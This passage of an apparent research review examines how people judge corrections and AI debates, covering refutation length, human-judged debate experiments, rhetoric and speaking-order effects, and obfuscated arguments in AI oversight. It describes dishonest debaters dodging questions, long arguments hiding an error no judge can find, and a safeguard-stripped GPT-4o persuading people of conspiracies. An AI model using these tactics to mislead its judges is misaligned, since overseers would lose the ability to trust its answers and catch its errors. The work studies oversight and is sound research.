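Rousseau finds this puzzling because other researchers had argued that people give up a false belief only when they see how it conflicts with what scientists know. Ferrero and colleagues had given teachers refutations of about 150 words. The teachers' belief in the myths fell, but it returned almost to its old level within 30 days. Rousseau suggests brief rebuttals may work better because people prefer simple explanations.

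That comparison is weak, since the two teams tested different people with different myths. Kowalski and Taylor found that long refutations, given as lectures on psychological misconceptions, still had an effect on students two years later. Ferrero and colleagues also compared lengths within their own experiment. They added about 180 words on where a myth came from, and the longer text worked no better than the shorter one.

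The four-word label may also have done well because the test was easy. Someone who remembers reading "This statement is false" can answer correctly a week later without having changed their mind. Newton and Salvi, whom Rousseau cites, raise a similar concern that participants in refutation experiments can guess what answer the researchers want. The label makes that answer just as clear as an explanation does.

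In *The Effect of Correcting Neuromyths on Students’ and Teachers’ Later Reasoning*, Lithander, Geraci and colleagues (2024) used a harder test. Participants judged the statements again and also rated the reasoning of people who acted on them. In one scenario, a student called Juan decides that he is a "kinesthetic learner", so he moves around and chews gum while reading a textbook. To spot the mistake, participants had to apply the correction to a new case.

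In the first experiment, 110 students took this test after a week, and the explanation again had no added benefit over the label alone. In the second, 122 other students took it after a month, and those who had read an explanation were better at rejecting both the neuromyths and the reasoning based on them. For the neuromyths, the explanation shifted ratings by an estimated 0.47 points on a five-point scale.

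The third experiment, with 104 teachers, is hard to interpret. According to the paper's results section, the label and the explanation improved accuracy about equally after a week, but according to its discussion, only the explanation helped. Neither correction changed how the teachers judged the scenarios. Teachers who said a neuromyth had influenced their teaching were less likely to reject it later, so for some of them, commitment to the belief may have mattered more than the length of the correction.

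### Giving a reason helps the correction last

In *The effectiveness of short‐format refutational fact‐checks* (2019), Ecker, O'Reilly and colleagues showed people claims in mock tweets, then either tagged the false ones as false or refuted them with the correct facts in 140 characters (about 25 words). Both corrections reduced belief in the false claims equally after a day, but the refutations had the larger effect after a week.

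The table shows whether adding a reason to a bare label reduced belief any further.

| Experiment | After a day | After a week | After a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithander and colleagues, 2021 | Not tested | No difference | No difference |
| Lithander and colleagues, 2024, students | Not tested | No difference | Reason helped |
| Ecker, O'Reilly and colleagues | No difference | Reason helped | Not tested |

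The experiments differ on when giving a reason starts to help, but it never helped at the earliest test. To explain this, Flynn and Li suggest in *How effective is refuting facts in short or long form* that people forget a claim had a "false" tag while the claim itself stays familiar, and that a refutation with facts gives them more to remember.

But even after a day, people who had read a short refutation relied less on the false claim when reasoning about a related situation. A label alone may change someone's answer to the original question before it changes how they think about the subject.

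Other research also suggests that giving reasons works better than a bare retraction. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) cites several studies, including one by Swire and colleagues, in which refutations with factual details worked better than labels. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (Siebert and Siebert, 2023) reports that longer explanations seem to work better than one-sentence ones.

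Extra text that doesn't address the claim helps less reliably. Siebert and Siebert describe an experiment in which Vraga, Bode and Tully added general tips on spotting fake news to short corrections by experts. The tips made the corrections no more effective. In another experiment, however, Hameleers found that adding a message about media literacy made a detailed refutation more effective.

Saying both what is wrong and what is right may be particularly useful. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* compared corrections that gave the false detail, the true detail or both. All lost some effect over time, but those with both details held up best, by about 0.2 standard deviations over the next best. In this respect, "This is wrong, the level falls" is better than a plain "This is wrong" because it at least offers a replacement answer.

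The early tests matter most for the ice-cube judge, who gives a verdict after ten minutes. A reason that mainly keeps people from forgetting the correction would have little time to help. Raters who compare AI answers usually decide just as quickly, so if the results carry over, a bare dismissal should be most effective when people are producing training data.

### What the meta-analyses say about detail

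*Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Sally Chan, Dolores Albarracín and colleagues, covered experiments with 6,878 participants and found that more detailed corrections reduced belief in misinformation more. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, one of the researchers, went further in the Association for Psychological Science's *Counterarguments Are Critical to Debunking Misinformation*, calling it "largely ineffective" to say that something is false or explain it only briefly. Her statement is hard to reconcile with the neuromyth experiments, in which saying that something was false worked for at least a week.

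The meta-analysis also produced a surprise, because more detailed corrections went with *more* misinformation surviving the correction. This looks like a contradiction, but it needn't be. Suppose that a false story raises belief by M and the correction then removes D. The part that persists is

P = M − D.

If M is fixed, a larger D means a smaller P, so both can be larger only if M is larger too. For instance, a weak falsehood might raise belief by 2 units, and a brief correction might remove 1 and leave 1. If a stronger falsehood raises belief by 3 units, a detailed correction could remove more (1.6) and still leave more (1.4).

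So researchers may have written longer corrections for more convincing falsehoods. The two correlations may also have come from partly different experiments, since many experiments measure only D or only P. Either possibility makes the result poor evidence that detail helps misinformation persist. It also makes the favourable correlation weaker evidence than an experiment that randomly assigns people to short or long corrections.

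Chan and Albarracin's later meta-analysis, on scientific misinformation, also found that detailed corrections worked better. Its average effect was 0.11, a figure that Butler and colleagues dispute. In their reply, Chan and Albarracin explain that this average combines the belief that corrections removed with the belief that persisted, which they counted as negative. An average of zero would therefore mean that corrections removed as much belief as they left, not that they had no effect. The correction effect alone was 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). The true effect may be smaller, because the pattern of results suggests that some researchers didn't publish studies in which corrections failed.

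The American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* likewise recommends giving a detailed reason why the misinformation is wrong. It also cites evidence that rude corrections work as well as polite ones, so a dismissive tone may hurt an objector less than the votes on AI leaderboards suggest.

### The overkill backfire effect

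For years, science communicators heard the opposite advice. In *The Debunking Handbook Part 3*, Cook (2011) warned of an "overkill backfire effect", in which too many counterarguments strengthen the belief they are meant to refute. Cook wrote that three arguments reduced a myth's influence but twelve reinforced it, because "a simple myth is more cognitively attractive than an over-complicated correction". Cook therefore advised communicators to keep their refutations lean and easy to read.

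Cook's evidence for this claim came from a 2007 review about how easy or difficult thinking feels and from Reber and Schwarz's experiment on colored text, which has not replicated well. If the claim were right, evaluators could prefer a one-sentence objection to a twelve-step solution just because the objection is shorter.

Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues later tested the advice directly by giving people ambiguous claims with different numbers of strong, weak or irrelevant counterarguments. According to Flynn and Li's *What effect does the number of counterarguments have on reducing misperceptions*, four to six counterarguments reduced belief at least as much as two did, and whether they reduced it more depended on their strength. Irrelevant counterarguments didn't help, but they didn't weaken the relevant ones either. If people averaged the strength of the arguments, as they seem to do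 with the side effects of drugs, adding irrelevant ones should have made the rebuttal less effective.

Cook has since withdrawn the warning. Cook and BaerbelW (2020), in *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, write that the only study to test the effect directly found no evidence for it, and that more relevant counterarguments generally reduce misconceptions more. This is reasonable advice for anyone correcting a myth, but the experiments used at most six counterarguments, fewer than the twelve Cook had warned about. The claims tested were also ambiguous, which may have made people unusually willing to change their minds.

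Something like the overkill effect seems to occur when people have to produce the arguments themselves. In *When less is more and more is less* (2019), people read a testimonial in favour of physician-assisted suicide and then came up with either two or seven counterarguments. Among those who enjoy thinking hard, the people who produced seven ended up more favourable to assisted suicide than those who produced two. They may have found it hard to think of seven and concluded that the case against it was weak. Among those who don't enjoy thinking hard, seven counterarguments worked better than two. This result is a poor guide to the ice-cube case, though, because a judge who reads a solution doesn't have to invent its steps.

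Adding more to a rebuttal sometimes makes no difference. Schmid and Betsch's *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* examines how to answer a speaker who denies established science. Leaving the speaker unanswered made the audience less favourable to things like vaccination. Presenting the facts helped, and so did exposing the speaker's rhetorical tricks, but there was no evidence that doing both was better than doing one. Because the audiences heard an attack and then a reply, this research is closer to a debate than most work on corrections.

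The order of myth and fact in a correction also matters little. Swire-Thompson and colleagues gave 588 Americans a misleading article about climate change and then a correction. Some people read the myth first, some read the fact first, and others read only the facts. Average scores for accurate beliefs about climate change were between 3.50 and 3.64 out of 5 in all three groups. The groups differed more on a single question. People who read the myth first thought that 77% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, compared with about 88% in the other groups. After four experiments, the researchers still concluded that format makes little difference if a correction has the key ingredients.

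Challenger, Sumner and Bott (2022), in *COVID-19 myth-busting*, similarly found only small differences between three formats, and only for myths that people had believed fairly strongly. But all of their graphics included an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done as well without one.

### AI systems that argue with facts

Some of the best evidence for detailed refutations comes from conversations with chatbots. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 127 true,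 one misleading and none false.

A dialogue takes longer than a label, responds to the person and may feel friendly. *Just the facts* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, varied the chatbot's instructions to find out which of these differences mattered. The effect largely disappeared when the chatbot had to argue without facts and evidence. Boissin and colleagues (2025) also found that the dialogues worked about as well when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so the effect doesn't depend on people trusting AI.

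These experiments suggest that people change their minds when somebody answers their particular reasons. A bare dismissal can't answer those reasons, and neither can a long explanation written before anybody has objected. This is a reason to let the author of the ice-cube solution reply to the point about the trapped air.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of detail more directly in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025). In three experiments with nearly 77,000 people, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Conversations with more of these claims were more persuasive, and differences in information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence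 worked better than the other strategies they tried, such as storytelling or moral appeals.

When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to pack in information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. If the number of claims in a conversation also rose from 10 to 25 (invented figures), the number of inaccurate claims would rise from about 2 to between 9 and 10, and the conversation would still be more persuasive.

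Information density is closer to what Hu and colleagues call information mass than to length, because a writer can fill a page without making a checkable claim. Information mass seems to explain why AI judges prefer longer answers. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI also out-persuaded debate champions, but that result alone doesn't show whether the AI was more persuasive because it gave more facts.

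### What changes when the refutation is false

The memory effects probably carry over to false refutations. People are likely to forget an unexplained "false" tag whether or not it was right, and a reason is likely to help them remember both true and false objections.

The success of bare labels may not carry over to an anonymous objector, because participants had good reason to trust the researchers, as readers do with fact-checkers. Lithander and colleagues never labelled a true statement false. Doing so for some participants, and correcting the record afterwards, would show whether four words from a trusted source are enough to make people reject something true.

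The neuromyths were also easy to refute, because each was a single sentence with no argument behind it. A label only had to outweigh what the participant remembered hearing, whereas a judge who reads "This is wrong, the level falls" has just read twelve steps defending the claim. None of these experiments tested a bare refutation against a long defense of the claim it refutes, so we can't tell from them how much of the label's effect would remain in that case.

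Detailed arguments can persuade people of false things. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered it. Instructing the model to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but nobody can impose that rule on an anonymous objector.

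A dishonest objector is therefore usually more likely to win by giving reasons, perhaps many. On this evidence, a false objection to the ice-cube solution would be more convincing with a paragraph about the density of air, provided the defender can't reply and refute the added claims.

In the experiments where people read a correction, relevant detail either made it more convincing or made no difference. But these corrections were in plain language and at most a few hundred words long. The ice-cube solution is no longer than that, but its step 6 is much harder to accept. Nobody has tested whether adding a true explanation that readers can't follow is worse than adding none.

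## How well human judges decide after hearing both sides

People who read a correction usually don't see a reply to it. In a debate, whoever wrote the ice-cube solution could answer the objection before the judge decides. If false claims are harder to defend than to expose, as Irving and colleagues expect, judges who hear both sides should usually pick the right one. Researchers have tested this with human judges since 2019. The judges mostly did better after a debate than after hearing a single adviser, but in the newest experiments a large share still chose the wrong side.

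### Physics puzzles

The earliest results come from Barnes and colleagues, who started with free-form debates in which an honest and a dishonest debater took turns writing up to 350 characters. They first planned to have workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, judge the transcripts, but worried that the workers would rush. They switched to more capable judges, who could question the debaters. Even very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate didn't reliably find the right answer.

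Dishonest debaters often got away with not answering questions. In one debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the ice had frozen unevenly and its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections a debater had addressed, and in many debates each side just repeated its best point in slightly different words.

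Barnes and colleagues also thought honest debaters did worse when they could only attack than when they built the argument and the dishonest debater attacked it. A dishonest debater would often break the problem down in a misleading way and then make a series of claims that were each true. If the case was compelling, the honest debater had to spend the debate attacking it. If attacking were easier regardless of the truth, honest debaters should have done well in that role too.

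That is only an impression, because Barnes and colleagues give no counts and kept changing the questions, the judges and the rules. They also knew that attack and defense are unequal in competitive policy debate. In their later format, both sides present a case and attack the other's at the same time, so neither side is limited to criticizing.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Later researchers often used reading comprehension instead of physics. The debaters read a science-fiction story of about 5,000 words, and the judge, who hasn't read it, chooses between two answers to a question about it. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tried this with one turn of debate and then with two, and neither helped the judges.

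In a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies, in which a single adviser argued for one answer. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. Judges could ask for as many rounds as they wanted, and they knew that the passages debaters quoted were genuine. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used AI debaters and limited each argument to 150 words. People were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers, 78% with a single adviser and 88% with a debate. Judges who could ask questions during the debate did no better than those who read a finished transcript.

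Verified quotations make these debates easier to judge than the ice-cube puzzle, because a line from a story can settle a question about it. No quotation will show a novice that room air holds up a bubble. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which it is right.

Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges made mistakes. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument. The judge stopped after a single round in a quarter of them, and immediately after switching sides in another 8%. There were only about 25 wrong verdicts, so these shares are rough. A false objection should do best with judges who stop this early, because they decide before anyone can answer the argument that has just convinced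 them.

### Debates about facts

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports one of two later experiments that used factual questions on which judges already had opinions. The 68 judges were recruited in the United States, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged claims from a set of 121, such as whether homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o then argued for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could ask questions. Accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. When one copy of GPT-4o acted as a consultant instead, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

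*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used less familiar scientific and technological subjects, including the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers collected 507 judgments in several conditions. They wrote the questions so that a false general belief, such as the belief that supersonic aircraft never existed, would push people towards the wrong answer. The debaters, both Claude Opus 4.5, had three turns of at most 100 words each. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy.

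Debate has a similar advantage over a single adviser in all four experiments, even though their questions, debaters and length limits differ.

| Experiment | Debaters | Right after one adviser | Right after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | AI | 60% | 70% |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | AI | 49% | 58% |

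About nine points of the 16-point gain in the last experiment could have come from guessing, because the judges started below 50% and would have improved by that much if they had flipped a coin. After the debate, 53 of 92 judges were right, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. However, in another group, accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after people read debates and before they discussed them. The two groups together were right about 61% of the time, which would be unlikely by chance.

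### When the AI is usually right

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the adviser is wrong half the time. Ordinary chatbots are right more often than that, and their users are aware of this.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) studied this harder case. They gave 106 freelancers in Britain 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, with a warning that its answers were usually but not always correct. They then spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions on what to look up.

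The suggestions didn't help. Participants were right 73% of the time with them and 74% without them. Each participant spent 16 hours on research but would have done just as well by agreeing with every GPT-4 answer, since GPT-4 was right 75% of the time.

Doing research even made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Some explained that they assumed an answer was right because they had found nothing to contradict it. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor information that supports existing beliefs. This bias gives the first long answer an advantage over anything the judge might find later. But these participants had no opponent telling them the answer was wrong. An objection, true or false, would have given them the contradiction they couldn't find.

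In a smaller preliminary experiment, 192 people answered hard questions with help from GPT-3.5. Half of them also read a short argument for each possible answer, with no rebuttals. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, so neither group did better than GPT-3.5 alone, which was right 75% of the time.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, participants did best when they didn't consult the chatbot at all, and each extra turn of conversation was associated with 7% lower odds of a correct answer. Hard questions probably led to longer conversations, so talking may not have caused the mistakes. But the pattern suggests that people answered what they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the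 rest. They could do this without judging an argument, and they would then be unable to catch a confident false claim on an unfamiliar subject.

### Several judges and a vote

Several judges together might be more reliable than one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* combined people's answers into group votes. The accuracy of a simple majority vote rose from 43.1% before a debate to 62.5% after it. The accuracy of a weighted vote, in which confident judges count for more, rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for humans in the experiment. Discussing a debate in small groups did not improve accuracy, with 63.0% of people right before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

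Weighting by confidence works only if confident judges are more often right, and here they were. Among people who had read debates, those at least 75% sure of their answer were right 74% of the time. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern in their debates about stories, where judges at least 75% sure were right 94% of the time.

Voting can also make errors more likely. If three judges decide independently and each is right 58% of the time, their majority is right about 62% of the time. But if each has a 60% chance of accepting a particular false objection because it fits what most people believe about floating ice, the majority accepts it about 65% of the time. Adding more judges would make the mistake more likely still, and weighting votes by confidence would give more influence to judges who are confident but wrong.

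In the same experiment, results from panels of AI judges hinted that wrong positions can be more persuasive than right ones. The researchers told each AI judge which general belief to start with, showed the panel a debate and let the judges discuss it. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone held the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge who alone held the wrong answer. In panels that mixed different AI models and gave them different personas, lone judges abandoned right answers less often (18.7%) than wrong ones (25.8%). The researchers note that some AI judges may simply have stuck more firmly to their assigned beliefs. Among the human judges, debate changed far more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

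### Adding rhetoric to one side

In all these debates, both sides argued under the same instructions. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether one side could gain by changing its style. Their AI debaters argued over four detective stories about minor crimes. One debater accused the real culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of a mystery website had most often thought guilty. Each debate had six turns, two each for setting out the facts, arguing and rebutting. The debaters could interpret the evidence as they liked but couldn't invent any.

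The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to make them wordier, fill them with professional jargon, base them on a fallacy such as a false dilemma, or keep returning to the facts from the opening turn. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate, and those who chose the right suspect earned an extra 50 cents.

The rhetoric gave the side using it an estimated advantage of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right. When the first speaker used it, 66.9% of judges chose the first speaker, compared with 49.7% when the second speaker used it. The estimated advantage is half of this difference of about 17 points.

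Wordiness had the largest estimated effect, at 11.1 points, but with only 72 judges the interval runs from −0.8 to 22.3. None of the four styles had a statistically significant effect on its own, and there was no evidence that their effects differed. The wordy versions also included an added supporting reason, which may explain their estimated advantage. Still, if length mattered at all in this experiment, it probably helped the longer side rather than a short objector.

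In the original debates, 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker, slightly more than when the first speaker used rhetoric. So the whole shift seems to come from second speakers, who did much better with rhetoric than without it. But only 72 people judged the original debates, so the 70.8% could easily be off by ten points.

The researchers also filtered the rewritten debates before any human saw them. Six AI models judged each debate, and the researchers kept it only if the rewriting moved at least one model towards the rewritten side and none away from it. Otherwise, they generated a new version. This filtering probably makes the effect larger than ordinary wordiness or jargon would produce. The selected debates may still fairly represent those of a debater trained to win, since training also reinforces whatever sways the judge.

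Recognizing biased rhetoric didn't make judges more accurate. The 88 people who correctly identified the more biased side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But the biased side was right half the time, so choosing it less often didn't help them identify the culprit. About 52% of these 88 people chose correctly, compared with 51% of the others.

### Does it help to speak first?

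Speaking order seemed to matter more than rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, but only 41% when it spoke second. In the debates without added rhetoric, the figures were 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker.

The design can't establish whether speaking first helped the true side, because each story always used the same order. The true side spoke first in the stories about a missing quarterback and a diamond necklace, where 72% and 66% of the judges who explained their decisions were right. It spoke second in the stories about a briefcase and a leprechaun's trophy, where the figures were 29% and 51%. The first two stories may have been easier to solve. To find out, the researchers would have to run each story in both orders.

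Some evidence also suggests that speaking last helps. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the debaters wrote at the same time because an earlier experiment had suggested that judges can favor the second speaker when debaters take turns. An objection to the ice-cube solution has to come after it, so the solution gets any advantage from speaking first, and the objection gets any advantage from speaking last unless the solution's author can reply.

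Judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment were right slightly more than half the time overall. The most confident judges were right less than half the time, unlike the confident judges in the other experiments. Judges who knew detective stories well were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who knew them least.

Physical evidence did seem to help. In the necklace story, the culprit wore pointed heels that left dents in the carpet, while the innocent suspect wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Of the 34 judges who based their decision on physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with 4 of the 16 who relied on something else. One judge found the case against the man in the baggy suit more persuasive because his pockets gave him a better opportunity. Like the weight of the trapped air in the ice-cube puzzle, the pockets are appealing evidence because they are real and easy to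 picture, but they don't settle the question.

### One explanation that argues both ways

A chatbot can also give both sides itself. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people AI answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from India's engineering entrance exams. Participants had finished high school, so they knew the basics but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct verdict.

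There were five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answers. Each of the other four also saw either an argument for the answer, arguments for and against it, the AI model's full reasoning trace (the text it generates while working towards an answer) or a summary of that trace.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
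| Nothing | 61% | 54% | 53.8% |
| Argument for it | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 65% | 51% | 56.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 54% | 60.4% |

(Elsewhere in the paper, some of the figures for correct answers differ by about a point.)

Palod and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that only two-sided explanations improved people's ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy was 60.4% with two-sided explanations and 60.4% with full traces. The gap between acceptance of correct and wrong answers was also similar, at 21 points for two-sided explanations and 22 for full traces, compared with 7 for bare answers.

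The trace raised acceptance of correct answers by 15 points and did not change acceptance of wrong ones, which contradicts the paper's claim that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. The summaries raised acceptance of correct answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, so two-sided explanations were not the only kind to do both.

Judges did accept wrong answers least often when they saw two-sided explanations, with the rate falling from 54% to 47%. This could be useful where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a correct one. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop could easily be chance.

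The full trace is the closest thing here to a long explanation that the reader can't check. It is much longer than its summary, but there is no sign that its length made people reject correct answers. They accepted more correct answers after reading it, with little change for wrong ones. However, participants called the trace helpful for understanding the AI's reasoning in only 56.5% of cases, the lowest rate of any explanation. People who said they had no idea how to solve a problem were right 58.9% of the time with the trace, compared with 56.7% with two-sided explanations and 46.7% with bare answers.

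### False objections to correct answers

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a short false rebuttal. Both sides get about the same space in the debates, Liu and colleagues lengthened arguments but never shortened them, and the single advisers in consultancies speak at length. But two comparisons come fairly close, because they show what happens to a correct answer when somebody argues against it.

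In Palod and colleagues' table, people who read only an argument for a correct answer accepted it 75% of the time, and those who also read an argument against it still accepted it 68% of the time. The argument against a correct answer, in effect a false objection, lowered acceptance by about seven points. For wrong answers, adding the argument against lowered acceptance by 11 points, from 58% to 47%. True objections may therefore have been slightly more effective than false ones, but the groups are too small to be sure. Readers also knew that the same AI had produced both arguments, so an objector who sounds sure that the answer is wrong might lower acceptance more.

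The second comparison is more worrying. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, the adviser sometimes argued against the judge's initial answer. Judges switched to the wrong answer in 51% of the 140 sessions in which they were right and the adviser was wrong. They switched in 75% of the 83 sessions in which they were wrong and the adviser was right. These rates are close to the ones that matter most for the claim about short rebuttals. Judges were better at accepting true objections than at rejecting false ones, but they could tell them apart to some degree.

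The judges who gave up a correct answer had heard nobody defend it. When a second AI argued for it, far fewer judges switched. Among judges who were right before a debate, between 12% and 20% ended up wrong, depending on how confident they had been at the start. Debate also made judges less likely to give up a wrong answer, with between 33% and 62% switching to the right one. An opponent therefore made both true and false objections less persuasive, but had a larger effect on the false ones, as one would expect if falsehood is harder to defend.

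These advisers had three rounds and could cite sources, unlike someone who only writes "This is wrong, the level falls." The judges had also started with only an opinion, not a twelve-step solution. Both differences should make the lone sentence about the ice cube less persuasive than a lone adviser was about COVID-19. But the harder subject could make the sentence more persuasive, since most people can follow an argument about masks but may not be able to follow the defender's reply about the weight of air.

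## Objections that claim an error but cannot say where

An objector who can't fault any particular step of a solution can still insist that it contains a mistake. The objection "One of these twelve steps is wrong, but I don't know which" gives the defender nothing specific to answer. It can also be sincere and true, since people often know that a conclusion is false before they find the error. In the ice-cube puzzle, a patient judge could settle the matter by checking all twelve steps, but few judges have time to check hundreds.

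In debates about physics, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could defend a false answer with an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They had no fix for this. The honest debater knew that the answer was wrong but could only reply that each step had a small chance of being the bad one. A dishonest critic can give the same reply to a long, correct argument. Judges will therefore accept obfuscated arguments if they trust the argument in such cases, or reject long, correct ones if they trust the critic.

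### A number too large to factor

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. Fast tests can show that such a number is not prime without finding its factors, but finding them is so hard that a common form of encryption depends on the difficulty.

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048 has smaller prime factors. The honest debater reports that a test has found that it does, and supports the test with two claims:

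1. A certain lemma is true.
2. If the lemma is true, the test is always right when it finds that a number has factors.

The dishonest debater argues that RSA-2048 has no such factors, also with two claims:

1. It has no prime factor below a certain number X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of the dishonest debater's claims is false, but not which one. Anyone who could reliably tell which range contained a factor could factor the number by repeatedly narrowing the range. So the honest debater can only say that there must be an error somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the lemma and the test.

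If both sides keep breaking their claims into smaller ones, the judge sees nearly the same thing in each case:

| | Correct argument, false objection | Obfuscated argument, true objection |
|---|---|---|
| What the author says | Each step is very likely right | Each step is very likely right |
| What the critic says | There is an error, but I can't find it | There is an error, but I can't find it |
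| What the judge finds on checking a step | It is right | It is almost always right |

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would defeat debate. The honest debater could point out that checking a short proof about a test is much easier than factoring a huge number. If a critic can't find an error in the proof, there probably isn't one, but failing to find a factor of the number shows very little.

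The judge therefore needs to know how likely the critic would be to find an error if there was one. Suppose the judge starts out thinking an argument has a 50% chance of containing an error, and the critic objects whether or not it does. If the critic would find any error 90% of the time, failing to name one should lower the judge's estimate to 9%. If the critic would find it only 5% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 49%. An honest defender may know that the critic's success rate is closer to 90% and still have no way to convince the judge.

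The physics debates had fewer obvious giveaways than the RSA example. Barnes and Christiano believed they could make obfuscated arguments for all the questions they were studying, and that a judge couldn't tell these from honest ones, but they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. One commenter suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed this was the obvious next step, but worried that an expert's reasons for suspicion might be hard to justify to a judge.

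### How sure the judge has to be of each step

A judge can be nearly certain of each step in a long argument and still have good reason to doubt its conclusion. If every step must be right and errors are independent, the probability that the whole argument is sound is the product of the probabilities that each step is right, which shrinks as steps are added.

| Confidence in each step | All 12 steps right | All 200 steps right |
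|---|---|---|
| 95% | 54% | Less than 0.01% |
| 99% | 89% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 82% |

A judge who is 99% confident in each of an explanation's 200 steps should think there is an 87% chance of an error somewhere. An objector who claims there is an error without naming a step is only stating what follows from the judge's own confidence levels. A short objection can therefore beat a long correct explanation even if the judge reasons well and has no bias towards brevity, confidence or criticism. To be 90% sure of the whole explanation, the judge would need to be 99.95% sure of each step. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often had to be at least 99% confident in a single claim to favour the honest side, and thought this requirement was probably unreasonable.

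Spot checks don't help much. If exactly one of the 200 steps is wrong, checking ten at random finds it only 5% of the time. A judge who initially thought a single error was as likely as none would go from 50% to 51% confidence in the argument after ten clean checks. Even checking 100 steps would miss the error half the time, if there is one.

The table is too pessimistic when errors are not independent, which helps the honest side. A judge may be 99% sure of every step for the same reason, such as trusting the author's competence. The steps would then tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that all 200 are right could be close to 99%.

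Checking a few steps also reveals more when errors have a common cause. Suppose half of all authors are careful and make no mistakes, while the other half are careless and get one step in ten wrong (invented figures). Every careful author would pass ten random checks, but only about 35% of the careless ones would. Ten clean checks should therefore raise the judge's confidence that the author is careful from 50% to 74%. The judge loses this advantage with an obfuscated argument, because almost all its steps are right and the judge should expect clean checks anyway.

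### Why experts know more than they can show

An expert could avoid the problem by giving a shorter argument, but a layperson may not be able to check it. Barnes and Christiano think experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more answers than they could support in a reasonable time with steps a layperson could verify. Experts use concepts that make their reasoning compact, and they often trust these concepts because they have worked on many similar problems. Irving and colleagues had already noted in 2018 that people routinely reason with complex concepts in ways they can't formalise.

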